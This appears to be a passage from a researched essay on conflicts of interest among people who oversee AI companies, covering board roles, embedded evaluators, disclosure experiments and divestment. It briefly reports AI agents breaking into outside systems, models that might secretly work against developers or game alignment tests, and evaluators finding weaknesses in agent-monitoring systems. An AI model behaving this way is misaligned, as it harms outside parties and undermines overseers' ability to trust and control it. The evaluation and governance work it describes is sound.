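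Kolter's refusal to answer in 2025 was no evidence either way, since he would presumably have given the same reply however often the committee had acted. The number came out only through a lawsuit. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. By 11 September, according to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view. There may have been good legal reasons for that, but the public could not tell whether the committee had missed the problem or had seen it and acted in private.

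### Paul Christiano's two jobs

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2023 he was one of the five original trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). He left the next year to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is still a senior technical adviser there.

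In September 2026 he also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had become a director of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation said he is a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters because a vote on the company's board would have disqualified him as the second separate foundation director that OpenAI had promised the attorneys general.

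According to a footnote to the foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself in his government job as a senior technical adviser "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal applies to his work at CAISI, not at OpenAI, and covers evaluations of every company's models, including Anthropic's and Google's.

The foundation did not explain why the recusal is so broad, but federal law may be the reason. A criminal conflict-of-interest statute generally bars officials from working on particular matters that would affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. Even an evaluation of a competitor's model might be such a matter, because a government finding that Claude or Gemini was dangerous could send customers to OpenAI and raise the value of the foundation's stake.

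The recusal keeps Christiano from evaluating OpenAI's models for the government while he oversees them for the foundation. It also keeps him from seeing new test results on competitors' unreleased models in the same month that he attends OpenAI's board meetings.

His recusal does not remove what he already knows. The OpenAI Foundation praised his work at CAISI on evaluating frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security, and he may well have learned other companies' secrets while doing it. He has to keep those from OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check that he does. His colleagues at CAISI may also find it awkward to criticise a model that he helped to oversee. The foundation announced no matching recusal from SSC discussions, so he could take part if the SSC discussed a finding by his own government office.

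The government can no longer use one of its best-qualified people to judge whether a model is dangerous. Christiano can still advise CAISI on standards and on research that does not involve OpenAI, but his experience is rarest in evaluation. He can no longer evaluate Anthropic's or Google's models either, although neither company had anything to do with the appointment. OpenAI's safety committee gains a second member with deep technical knowledge. This exchange is better for OpenAI than for the public, though it may be good for the public too, since the committee can stop a release and an adviser cannot.

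In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned people not to read his decision as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He sees a meaningful risk that humans will catastrophically and permanently lose control of AI in the very near term, and he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

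That advice is sensible because someone with his views might join a careful company because it was careful, or a careless one in the hope of improving it, so his joining is weak evidence of which kind OpenAI is. He also made the statement at the start of his service, before he could have learned much from it. If he says something quite different after a year on the committee, or resigns, that will be much better evidence. But OpenAI is not a listed company, so no securities rule would oblige it to publish his reasons for resigning.

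### Anthropic's trustees

The LTBT does more than most arrangements to separate oversight from financial interest. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity in the company, have no share in its profits and are paid only for their time. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

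Anthropic gave trustees one-year terms when it set up the trust in 2023. Trustees can evidently serve several terms in a row, since two of the original five, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, did not leave until January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Because the trustees choose their own successors, a trustee who became a nuisance would have more to fear from the other trustees than from Anthropic's managers, although the managers can make their preferences known.

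An overseer who owns no shares can still have an indirect tie. Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund. Moskovitz was at the same time an investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. There is no sign that this tie affected what Robinson did as a trustee, but a check of his shareholdings would have missed it.

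Bernanke's role is also a little mixed, since Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research as well as serve on the trust. People who help produce a company's work tend to think well of it. In his case the effect on safety is probably small, because the research concerns jobs and growth and has little to do with whether a model will obey its operators.

The trust's main power is over Anthropic's board. Shah has said that the trust appointed two of its directors, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and software executive Jay Kreps. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would. Even then, the founders and employees might together have enough votes to overrule the trust's majority.

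Critics doubt that the trustees would use even the power they have. None of the current trustees made a career in AI safety research, although Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on frontier models. Christiano, who did have that background, left in 2024. Critics also complain that the trustees work part-time, have no staff of their own, and were slow to fill board seats they had the right to fill. Part-time trustees without staff would have to rely on Anthropic's leaders for the facts and suggestions about whom to appoint.

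Defenders of the trust reply that Anthropic consults it on changes to the company's safety policy and sends it reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release. They describe the trust as a backstop that should leave the daily running of the company to others, and they say good boards often take months to find the right director. They add that legal control is worth something even when nobody has to use it, because managers know it is there.

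The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about which standard to apply. Part-time overseers who read management's reports are normal on corporate boards. The critics think such boards are too weak to govern a technology that might escape human control. If the danger is as the defenders describe it, and Anthropic's leaders say it is, the critics have the stronger argument. The reports trustees see before a release come from the company they are supposed to check, and a trustee without technical help would struggle to notice what was missing.

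Some of the critics' proposals are modest, such as having at least one trustee work full-time and having a researcher inside Anthropic report directly to the trust. The trust would employ this researcher, who would own no shares and whom the company could not fire. Another proposal is for the trust to choose directors without telling Anthropic's leaders until it has decided. The critic who suggested this was unsure it would be worthwhile, since leaders often know things about candidates that trustees don't.

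Bahl and Robinson, neither of whom held shares in Anthropic, both praised the company when they left. Bahl said that the seriousness of its leaders had impressed her, and Robinson was grateful that it remained in good hands. But Anthropic published these remarks in its own announcement, and it probably would not have given the same space to a trustee who left in anger, so the praise is best read as courtesy.

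### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic began with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how dangerous frontier models are. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR employees went to work inside Anthropic and that the company cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

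Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, but that publishing some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who are experts, own none of its shares, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

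Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which is sending staff to a $100 million training programme that Anthropic funds. Accenture is far too large to depend on that programme, but unlike METR, it has a business reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

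- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
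- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's position is different from the others'. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company that may one day be for sale has a financial interest in its possible buyers, even if it owns none of their shares, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI.

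NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the scheme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the participants, also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs, and OpenAI decides whether they may see more. Transluce's account is easy to believe because it had some reason to describe the terms generously, having just won this access and hoping for a larger assessment in 2027.

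| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | An investor's board observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and company equipment, much like an employee | Agreed separately with each; OpenAI decides on extra requests | Board meetings and papers, with exceptions |
| Pay | None from the company | None for METR or Transluce | Usually none for the seat, but the investor gains if the shares rise |
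| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require limited redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays | Does not arise, because the observer may not publish |
| Right to publish | Yes, and the company has no veto | Yes, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | No |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing, but Anthropic can end it | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Usually while the investor holds enough shares, until the company goes public |

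Evaluators do much better than observers on most of these terms. They see the models directly, whereas an observer sees what managers tell the board about them, and they can tell the public what they found. The observer does better only on the last row, because an investor can sue to keep a seat that its contract guarantees, while an evaluator that annoys the company may not get a second contract.

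### What the evaluators can say

Transluce keeps control of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The rule on internal-only models is a more serious limit, because Transluce will test at least one but won't be able to tell the public what it found. Models that a company uses only in-house can still do harm outside it, and the public has almost no other way to learn about them.

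Transluce can tell the SSC, which will receive the complete report. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and directly to the committee if that fails. This fixes one of the weaknesses of Kolter's position, because his committee will get technical findings that managers have not filtered. The public still depends on the committee to act on those findings.

Apollo Research negotiated terms that let it tell readers when information has been withheld. The terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and allow Apollo to explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. The rules on conversations with OpenAI's staff are stricter. If an engineer tells an evaluator that the company skipped a test, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish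 it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to report a refusal, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the deal with OpenAI. In Dye's model of disclosure, managers can hide bad news because outsiders are never sure that the managers have any news to hide. Reporting a refusal would remove that uncertainty, because readers would know that OpenAI was withholding something, even if they didn't know what it was.

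METR has gained more freedom to publish what it finds. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied several companies' best internal models, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. At Anthropic, METR may now publish unless the company has grounds to object.

METR has already used its outside access to correct Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly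 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence was not false. A board observer who read both versions could have noticed the same difference in tone, but would probably have broken a contract by pointing it out. METR could publish its criticism, but readers got its conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, as Brinsa complains.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks missing evidence is a larger problem than most people realise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of measuring whether AI might escape control is too young to have a settled method, so no one can audit that risk as accountants audit a company's books. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. If experts have to rely on judgement, she wants the evidence made public so that other experts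 can dispute it.

Her argument applies even to a completely independent evaluator, because an evaluator with no reason to bias its verdict may still lack a reliable way to reach one. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. That is surely true of a working method for making a biological weapon, but less clearly true of an estimate of how much AI has sped up research. A listener can reasonably give more weight to an evaluator's published measurements than to its overall opinion that a risk is low.

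### Friends, money and the standards of auditors

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes METR's independence and concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

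The last point is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors have a legal right of access that the bank cannot revoke, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR could then make that public, but the risk of embarrassment protects its access much less than a statute would.

METR's record partly addresses the complaint about friendships. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The first was at Anthropic and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. Both times they found new weaknesses and said so publicly. Reviewers with friendly ties to the companies were willing to publish unwelcome results, though outsiders can't tell whether reviewers without those ties would have published more damaging ones.

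Money is less of a worry with METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies do give it access and free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources. But donors presumably fund METR because it can study the best models. If the companies cut off its access, it would have to explain to donors what it could still do.

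METR is also connected to Christiano, OpenAI's new director. It began as a team within his Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. METR now assesses OpenAI, and Christiano sits on the committee to which Transluce, at least, can appeal against OpenAI's decisions. If METR has the same right of appeal, he could end up hearing a dispute between METR and OpenAI. His history with METR might make him quicker to see its point or more inclined to trust its findings, and either would be a reason for him to mention the connection.

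In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed safeguards for auditing AI companies, borrowing from financial auditing, which has dealt with similar problems for longer. They want auditors to disclose every financial relationship with the company they audit, standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy.

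The arrangements of late 2026 partly meet these standards. METR and Transluce take no fees, and OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. But the terms are far from uniform. Apollo and Transluce agreed to different conditions at the same company in the same week. Transluce plans to report its conditions in a common format from the AI Evaluator Forum, which will at least make them easier to compare.

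The companies also still choose who examines them. OpenAI picked its four assessors and must approve each member of Transluce's team. Screening for security risks is reasonable, since these people will handle valuable secrets, but a company that can veto examiners could also reject its toughest critics by claiming a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would have a separate body accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much as a board created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s does for the auditors of American listed companies. Companies could still choose their auditors, but auditors would have a reason not to be too lenient.

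Some of the paper's many authors have a conflict of interest themselves. They come from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if AI companies had to accept audits. That is a reason to be somewhat wary of the paper's claim that such audits are urgently needed. Its proposals on independence are easier to trust, because they would restrict what the authors' organisations could earn and whom they could hire.

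## Disclosure, recusal and divestment: what each repairs

The usual remedies for a conflict of interest, from weakest to strongest, are declaring the interest, staying out of decisions it affects, resigning, and selling the shares. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for auditors.

| Remedy | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Listeners' ignorance of the interest | The interest, and its influence on what the person says and decides |
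| Recusal | The person's influence on one decision | The interest, and the person's influence on everything else |
| Resignation | Their vote on all later decisions | The interest, and whatever they learned |
| Divestment | The financial interest | Friendships, reputation, settled opinions and promises of secrecy |

Recusal and divestment suit directors and officials better than investors who talk to reporters. Nobody can order a private investor to sell, and an investor giving an interview has no vote to sit out, so disclosure is often all the public can ask for.

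### The coin-jar experiment

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive advice. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and asked some of them, the estimators, to judge how much money was in each of six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

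Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, disclosed |
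|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who read the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who did not, but the advice had risen by $4. The estimators' errors grew by 30 percent, and the advisers earned more with disclosure than without it.

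Cain acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. Inflated advice sometimes pushed students towards the truth, because they tended to guess too low even when nobody had a reason to mislead them. Estimators who read the warning were right on average to within two cents, but individually they did worse because their guesses were more scattered. The fall in their earnings was also just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the rise in their errors was well past it.

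A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time each adviser had to write out the disclosure by hand and stayed with the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those rewarded for high estimates suggested $236,000 when the estimator did not know about the reward and $255,000 when the estimator did.

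*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. They may expect listeners to discount what they say, as the investor who inflated a safety score in the earlier example did. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. For either reason, an investor who begins an interview with "Full disclosure, I own shares in Anthropic" might feel freer to praise the company.

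People have trouble ignoring a number even when they know somebody chose it to mislead them. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some read a warning that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions still pulled their answers up or down, and the warnings made no measurable difference.

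### When disclosure helps

Later experiments have had mixed results on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm, but argue that disclosure works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. An AI investor's bias is likely to be subtler and often sincere.

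Feedback is scarce in AI too. Even in the coin-jar experiment, telling everybody the true values in the last three rounds did not help the estimators, though three rounds may be too few to learn from.

Disclosure seems to work better when people can do more in response than mentally adjust what they were told. A reporter who learns that a source owns shares can call someone who doesn't. People also discount biased advice more successfully when they see it beside less biased advice. Disclosure can also prevent conflicts of interest. In experiments where advisers could turn down a conflict, having to disclose it led some of them to do so.

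The same pressure can lead people to evade disclosure. Cain warns that people may go to some expense to avoid the exact conditions that trigger a disclosure rule. If investors had to declare shares they owned directly but not shares held through a fund, some would presumably invest through a fund instead.

### What an AI investor should disclose

"I'm an investor in the company" tells a listener very little. A more useful statement, from an invented investor, might run like this:

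"I own Anthropic shares worth about $40 million, roughly a third of what I have. I observed its board from 2022 until it went public, and my contract still forbids me to repeat what I heard there. I own nothing in OpenAI or Google, but a fund I invest in owns some Nvidia. I plan to sell half my Anthropic shares next summer and give the rest to charity."

A stake's size matters most relative to the investor's wealth. Its form matters too, because an option or a loan can respond to a change in the share price quite differently from a share. The dates of the board role show which models the investor could have heard about. Someone whose seat ended in November 2026 learned nothing in board meetings about a model the company tested in December. Because of the confidentiality terms, listeners should not infer anything from the absence of bad news.

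An investor should disclose holdings in rival companies, so that readers can tell whether the investor would gain from criticising one company or from alarm about all of them. The disclosure should also include plans to sell, which are easy to forget. An investor who intends to sell next summer has more reason to worry about next spring's headlines than one who will hold the shares for 20 years. The investor should also mention paid work for the company and close relatives who work there. Karnofsky's 2017 disclosure did this well, although he owned no shares.

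The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 companies in which Clifford, a venture investor who advised the prime minister on AI, had invested directly. It also lists his funds, his outside jobs and a relative's secondment to the department he was advising. While he held the post, he could not make new investments in AI companies and had to stay out of decisions about existing ones.

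The register does not give the value of any holding, so readers cannot tell whether a stake is large or small. It also describes Clifford's position in February 2025, so it does not show that he later took a job with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and the combination as "a clear conflict of interest".

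### Adam D'Angelo and recusal

Adam D'Angelo was a director of OpenAI while running Quora, a question-and-answer company. In 2023 Quora was building Poe, a service that Semafor described as a one-stop shop for chatbots from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Poe was therefore a customer of OpenAI, a distributor for its competitor Anthropic, and a rival to ChatGPT for users' attention.

Meyer quotes a post that Altman published at the end of November 2023, just after returning to the company. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board if the others thought it necessary. Altman had some reason to be gracious, since D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat and they now had to work together. But D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him, so Altman could easily have said nothing.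 He did not say which discussions D'Angelo had missed, so outsiders cannot check whether D'Angelo recused himself from the right ones.

Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that the director usually declares the conflict and the board decides what to do. Most boards, he said, let the director stay on the board but have them leave the room when the subject comes up. Chia added that some people consider this inadequate, because the director still has confidential information from both companies.

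Recusal works well when a decision is narrow. If OpenAI's board had been setting the price Quora paid for its models, D'Angelo could have left the room and had his absence recorded in the minutes. The vote to dismiss Altman was much harder to classify. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had launched a tool for building custom chatbots, which Quora's Poe also offered, and some observers suspected that this rivalry had influenced D'Angelo. The independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The choice of chief executive could still affect Poe in many ways, even though the vote was not about Poe.

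Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the dismissal, promised to recuse himself from matters involving Sierra, his company, which makes chatbots for businesses. Fortune (2024) reports that Sierra had already raised $110 million, and that Taylor saw no inherent conflict because his work at OpenAI concerned governance, not daily operations. That is a fair description of a chair's job, but governance includes deciding what OpenAI will sell, and that may include the same products Sierra sells.

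Recusal is even harder for a general opinion about safety. An opinion such as "OpenAI is careful" draws on years of meetings, friendships and product launches, so sitting out a single vote would not remove the influence that money may have had on it. The speaker could only recuse themselves by keeping quiet, and the public would then lose whatever they know. Christiano can recuse himself from model evaluations at his government job because an evaluation, unlike his opinion of OpenAI, is a distinct task that a colleague can take over.

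A speaker can still recuse themselves in part. An investor in Anthropic, for example, could discuss the dangers of AI in general but decline to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, and explain why. The audience would lose only the least reliable part of what the investor might have said.

### Reid Hoffman's resignation

Reid Hoffman, who had backed and advised OpenAI since it began in 2015, left its board in March 2023. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2023), his venture firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and his start-up Inflection AI was building similar technology. Hoffman wrote that leaving would "put to rest any downstream potential issues" for OpenAI and for the companies he had backed. In a passage quoted by NECN, he wondered whether his seat might appear to give some companies an economic advantage, though he said OpenAI had so far avoided any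 actual conflict.

Resignation goes further than recusal because nobody has to decide, item by item, when the director should leave the room. After Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023, he could no longer vote or receive new board papers. He still knew what he had learned as a director. He also kept his ties to Microsoft and Inflection, so a listener had no more reason in April than in February to think him impartial about OpenAI.

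Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gives a different account of Hoffman's departure. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it. The report appeared two days after Altman's dismissal, when people on every side had reasons to talk to reporters. If it is right, Altman, as chief executive, used a real conflict of interest to remove a director who oversaw him. D'Angelo, who also had an interest in a chatbot business, offered to leave but stayed on the board.

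Hoffman's conflict touched more of the board's work, because Inflection was training its own models to compete with OpenAI's, while Poe mostly resold other companies' models. But a rule that an independent person applied to both men would have been easier to trust than one that depended on the chief executive's wishes.

### Selling the shares: Ian Hogarth and Dan Hendrycks

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which started with £100 million of public money and later became the AI Security Institute. It was set up to research the safety of the most capable models. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave his commercial experience and connections across the industry as reasons for choosing him. Through that same experience and those connections, he had also become a shareholder in several of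 the companies his staff would study.

The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

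Private shares can take months to sell, and a chair waiting for a buyer still gains if the price goes up. The government dealt with this by fixing the price as of June 2023, when Hogarth took the job, so that he could not profit from anything the taskforce did before the sale. If a stake was worth £1 million that month and £2 million when a buyer signed, he would receive £1 million and the buyer would keep the difference.

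Clifford's later agreement to sell his own stake in Faculty was slightly weaker. He could receive less than the price on the day he signed but not more, so he would not have gained from good news about Faculty but might still have lost money from bad news before the sale.

Hogarth gave up a large gain by selling his stake in Anthropic. By press accounts, investors valued the company at about $4 billion in 2023 and about $1.1 trillion at its listing. It issued many new shares in between, so his stake would have grown by a smaller factor, but still enormously. His willingness to sell is good evidence that he wanted the job more than the money, but it doesn't show whether his institute's findings were right.

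He still had other ties after selling, including his partnership at Plural, a venture fund. He promised to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope and to share nothing confidential with it. The register shows his term as chair running until December 2025.

Dan Hendrycks sold his stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, after critics objected, not when he took a post. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) suggested that the company's products could supply the audit data the bill would require.

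Gray Swan (2024) responded within a week that it had no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor, and that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an adviser without pay or equity. The governor vetoed the bill that September, according to Fortune (2024), so Gray Swan never received any business the bill might have brought.

Gray Swan's denial was partly convincing, but a law that made AI companies worry about safety could have helped a company that sold AI security even if it sold no audits. Hendrycks removed that interest by giving up his shares. A reader comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the blog's estimate that they were worth about $20 million, which can only be a rough guess because the company had just launched. His arrangement with Elon Musk's xAI was similar. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) says he advised xAI for $1 a year and no equity.

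After giving up his shares, he could still want Gray Swan to succeed, because he had helped start it and continued to advise it. He also had a reputation for warning about AI, and divesting could not remove his interest in protecting it. Giving up the shares earlier would have been more convincing, since people who had already decided that he was acting for money could say he did it only because he had been caught. The bill's merits never depended on what he owned, and lawmakers could read it for themselves.

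Giving shares away is only a partial remedy if the recipient is a nonprofit that the donor runs, as with Moskovitz's Anthropic stake.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), a decision by the HATVP, the authority that oversees conflicts of interest in French public life, allowed him to start a consulting firm but set conditions. He could not lobby his main former ministries until May 2025, or approach ministers and advisers who had served alongside him for three years after they stopped working together. He also could not buy into companies he had recently supervised or dealt with as a minister. The HATVP suggested, but did not require, that he consult it before investing in any digital company.

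In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, the French AI company, through his consulting firm. He advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing. The rule about companies he had dealt with as a minister did not apply to Mistral, because it had not existed then. The lobbying conditions covered French ministries and officials but did not mention the European Union's institutions, which were then negotiating the AI Act.

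During those negotiations he argued publicly against rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that Mistral builds. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) names him alongside Mistral's early advisers and major shareholders. In September 2026 investors valued the company at more than €21 billion, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026). At that valuation, a 1 percent stake is worth at least €210 million.

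O defended himself under oath in May 2026. He said that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send the deputies his old quotations. He also said that the provisions he objected to entered the debate in September 2023, long after he had left government. The European Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, but that was still more than a year after he left.

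He argued that the law should regulate what people do with a technology, not the technology itself. Nobody regulates hammers, he said, but hitting someone with one is illegal. He added that a well-funded company like Mistral could cope with the rules but small start-ups would suffer. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike, whereas algorithms choose what people see. Readers can weigh these arguments without knowing what either speaker owns.

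He made one statement against his own interest. He now runs a company of about 30 people that sells educational AI to parents. He regretted that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses, including those involving children, even though the rules were not good for his business. This supports his claim that he does not simply oppose whatever costs him money.

If his views really were constant, his shares did not create them. But that would not address critics' other concern, which was what he had brought with him from office. At a hearing in February 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), the deputy Philippe Latombe described the case without naming O. He said that the HATVP's decision might seem too permissive, and that former officials in such a new field could reuse privileged information.

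Jean Maïa, the HATVP's president, replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own conditions, and said that a new inspection plan was meant to help. The HATVP had confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Three months later it approved his education company, again with conditions, in *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024). The ban on lobbying his old ministries has since expired.

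### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). Michigan Public (2025) reports that he also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

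American officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances unless they obtain a waiver. The Lever quotes one that the White House gave Sacks on 5 March 2025. It covered matters "of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning rules for the whole industry rather than, say, a contract with one company. He later received another for AI. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes the reasoning in the March waiver, which was that his remaining interests were a small part of his total assets and so unlikely to affect his integrity.

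Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks's spokeswoman told The New York Times that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. The second claim is plausible given how much he sold, but it doesn't address the holdings he kept.

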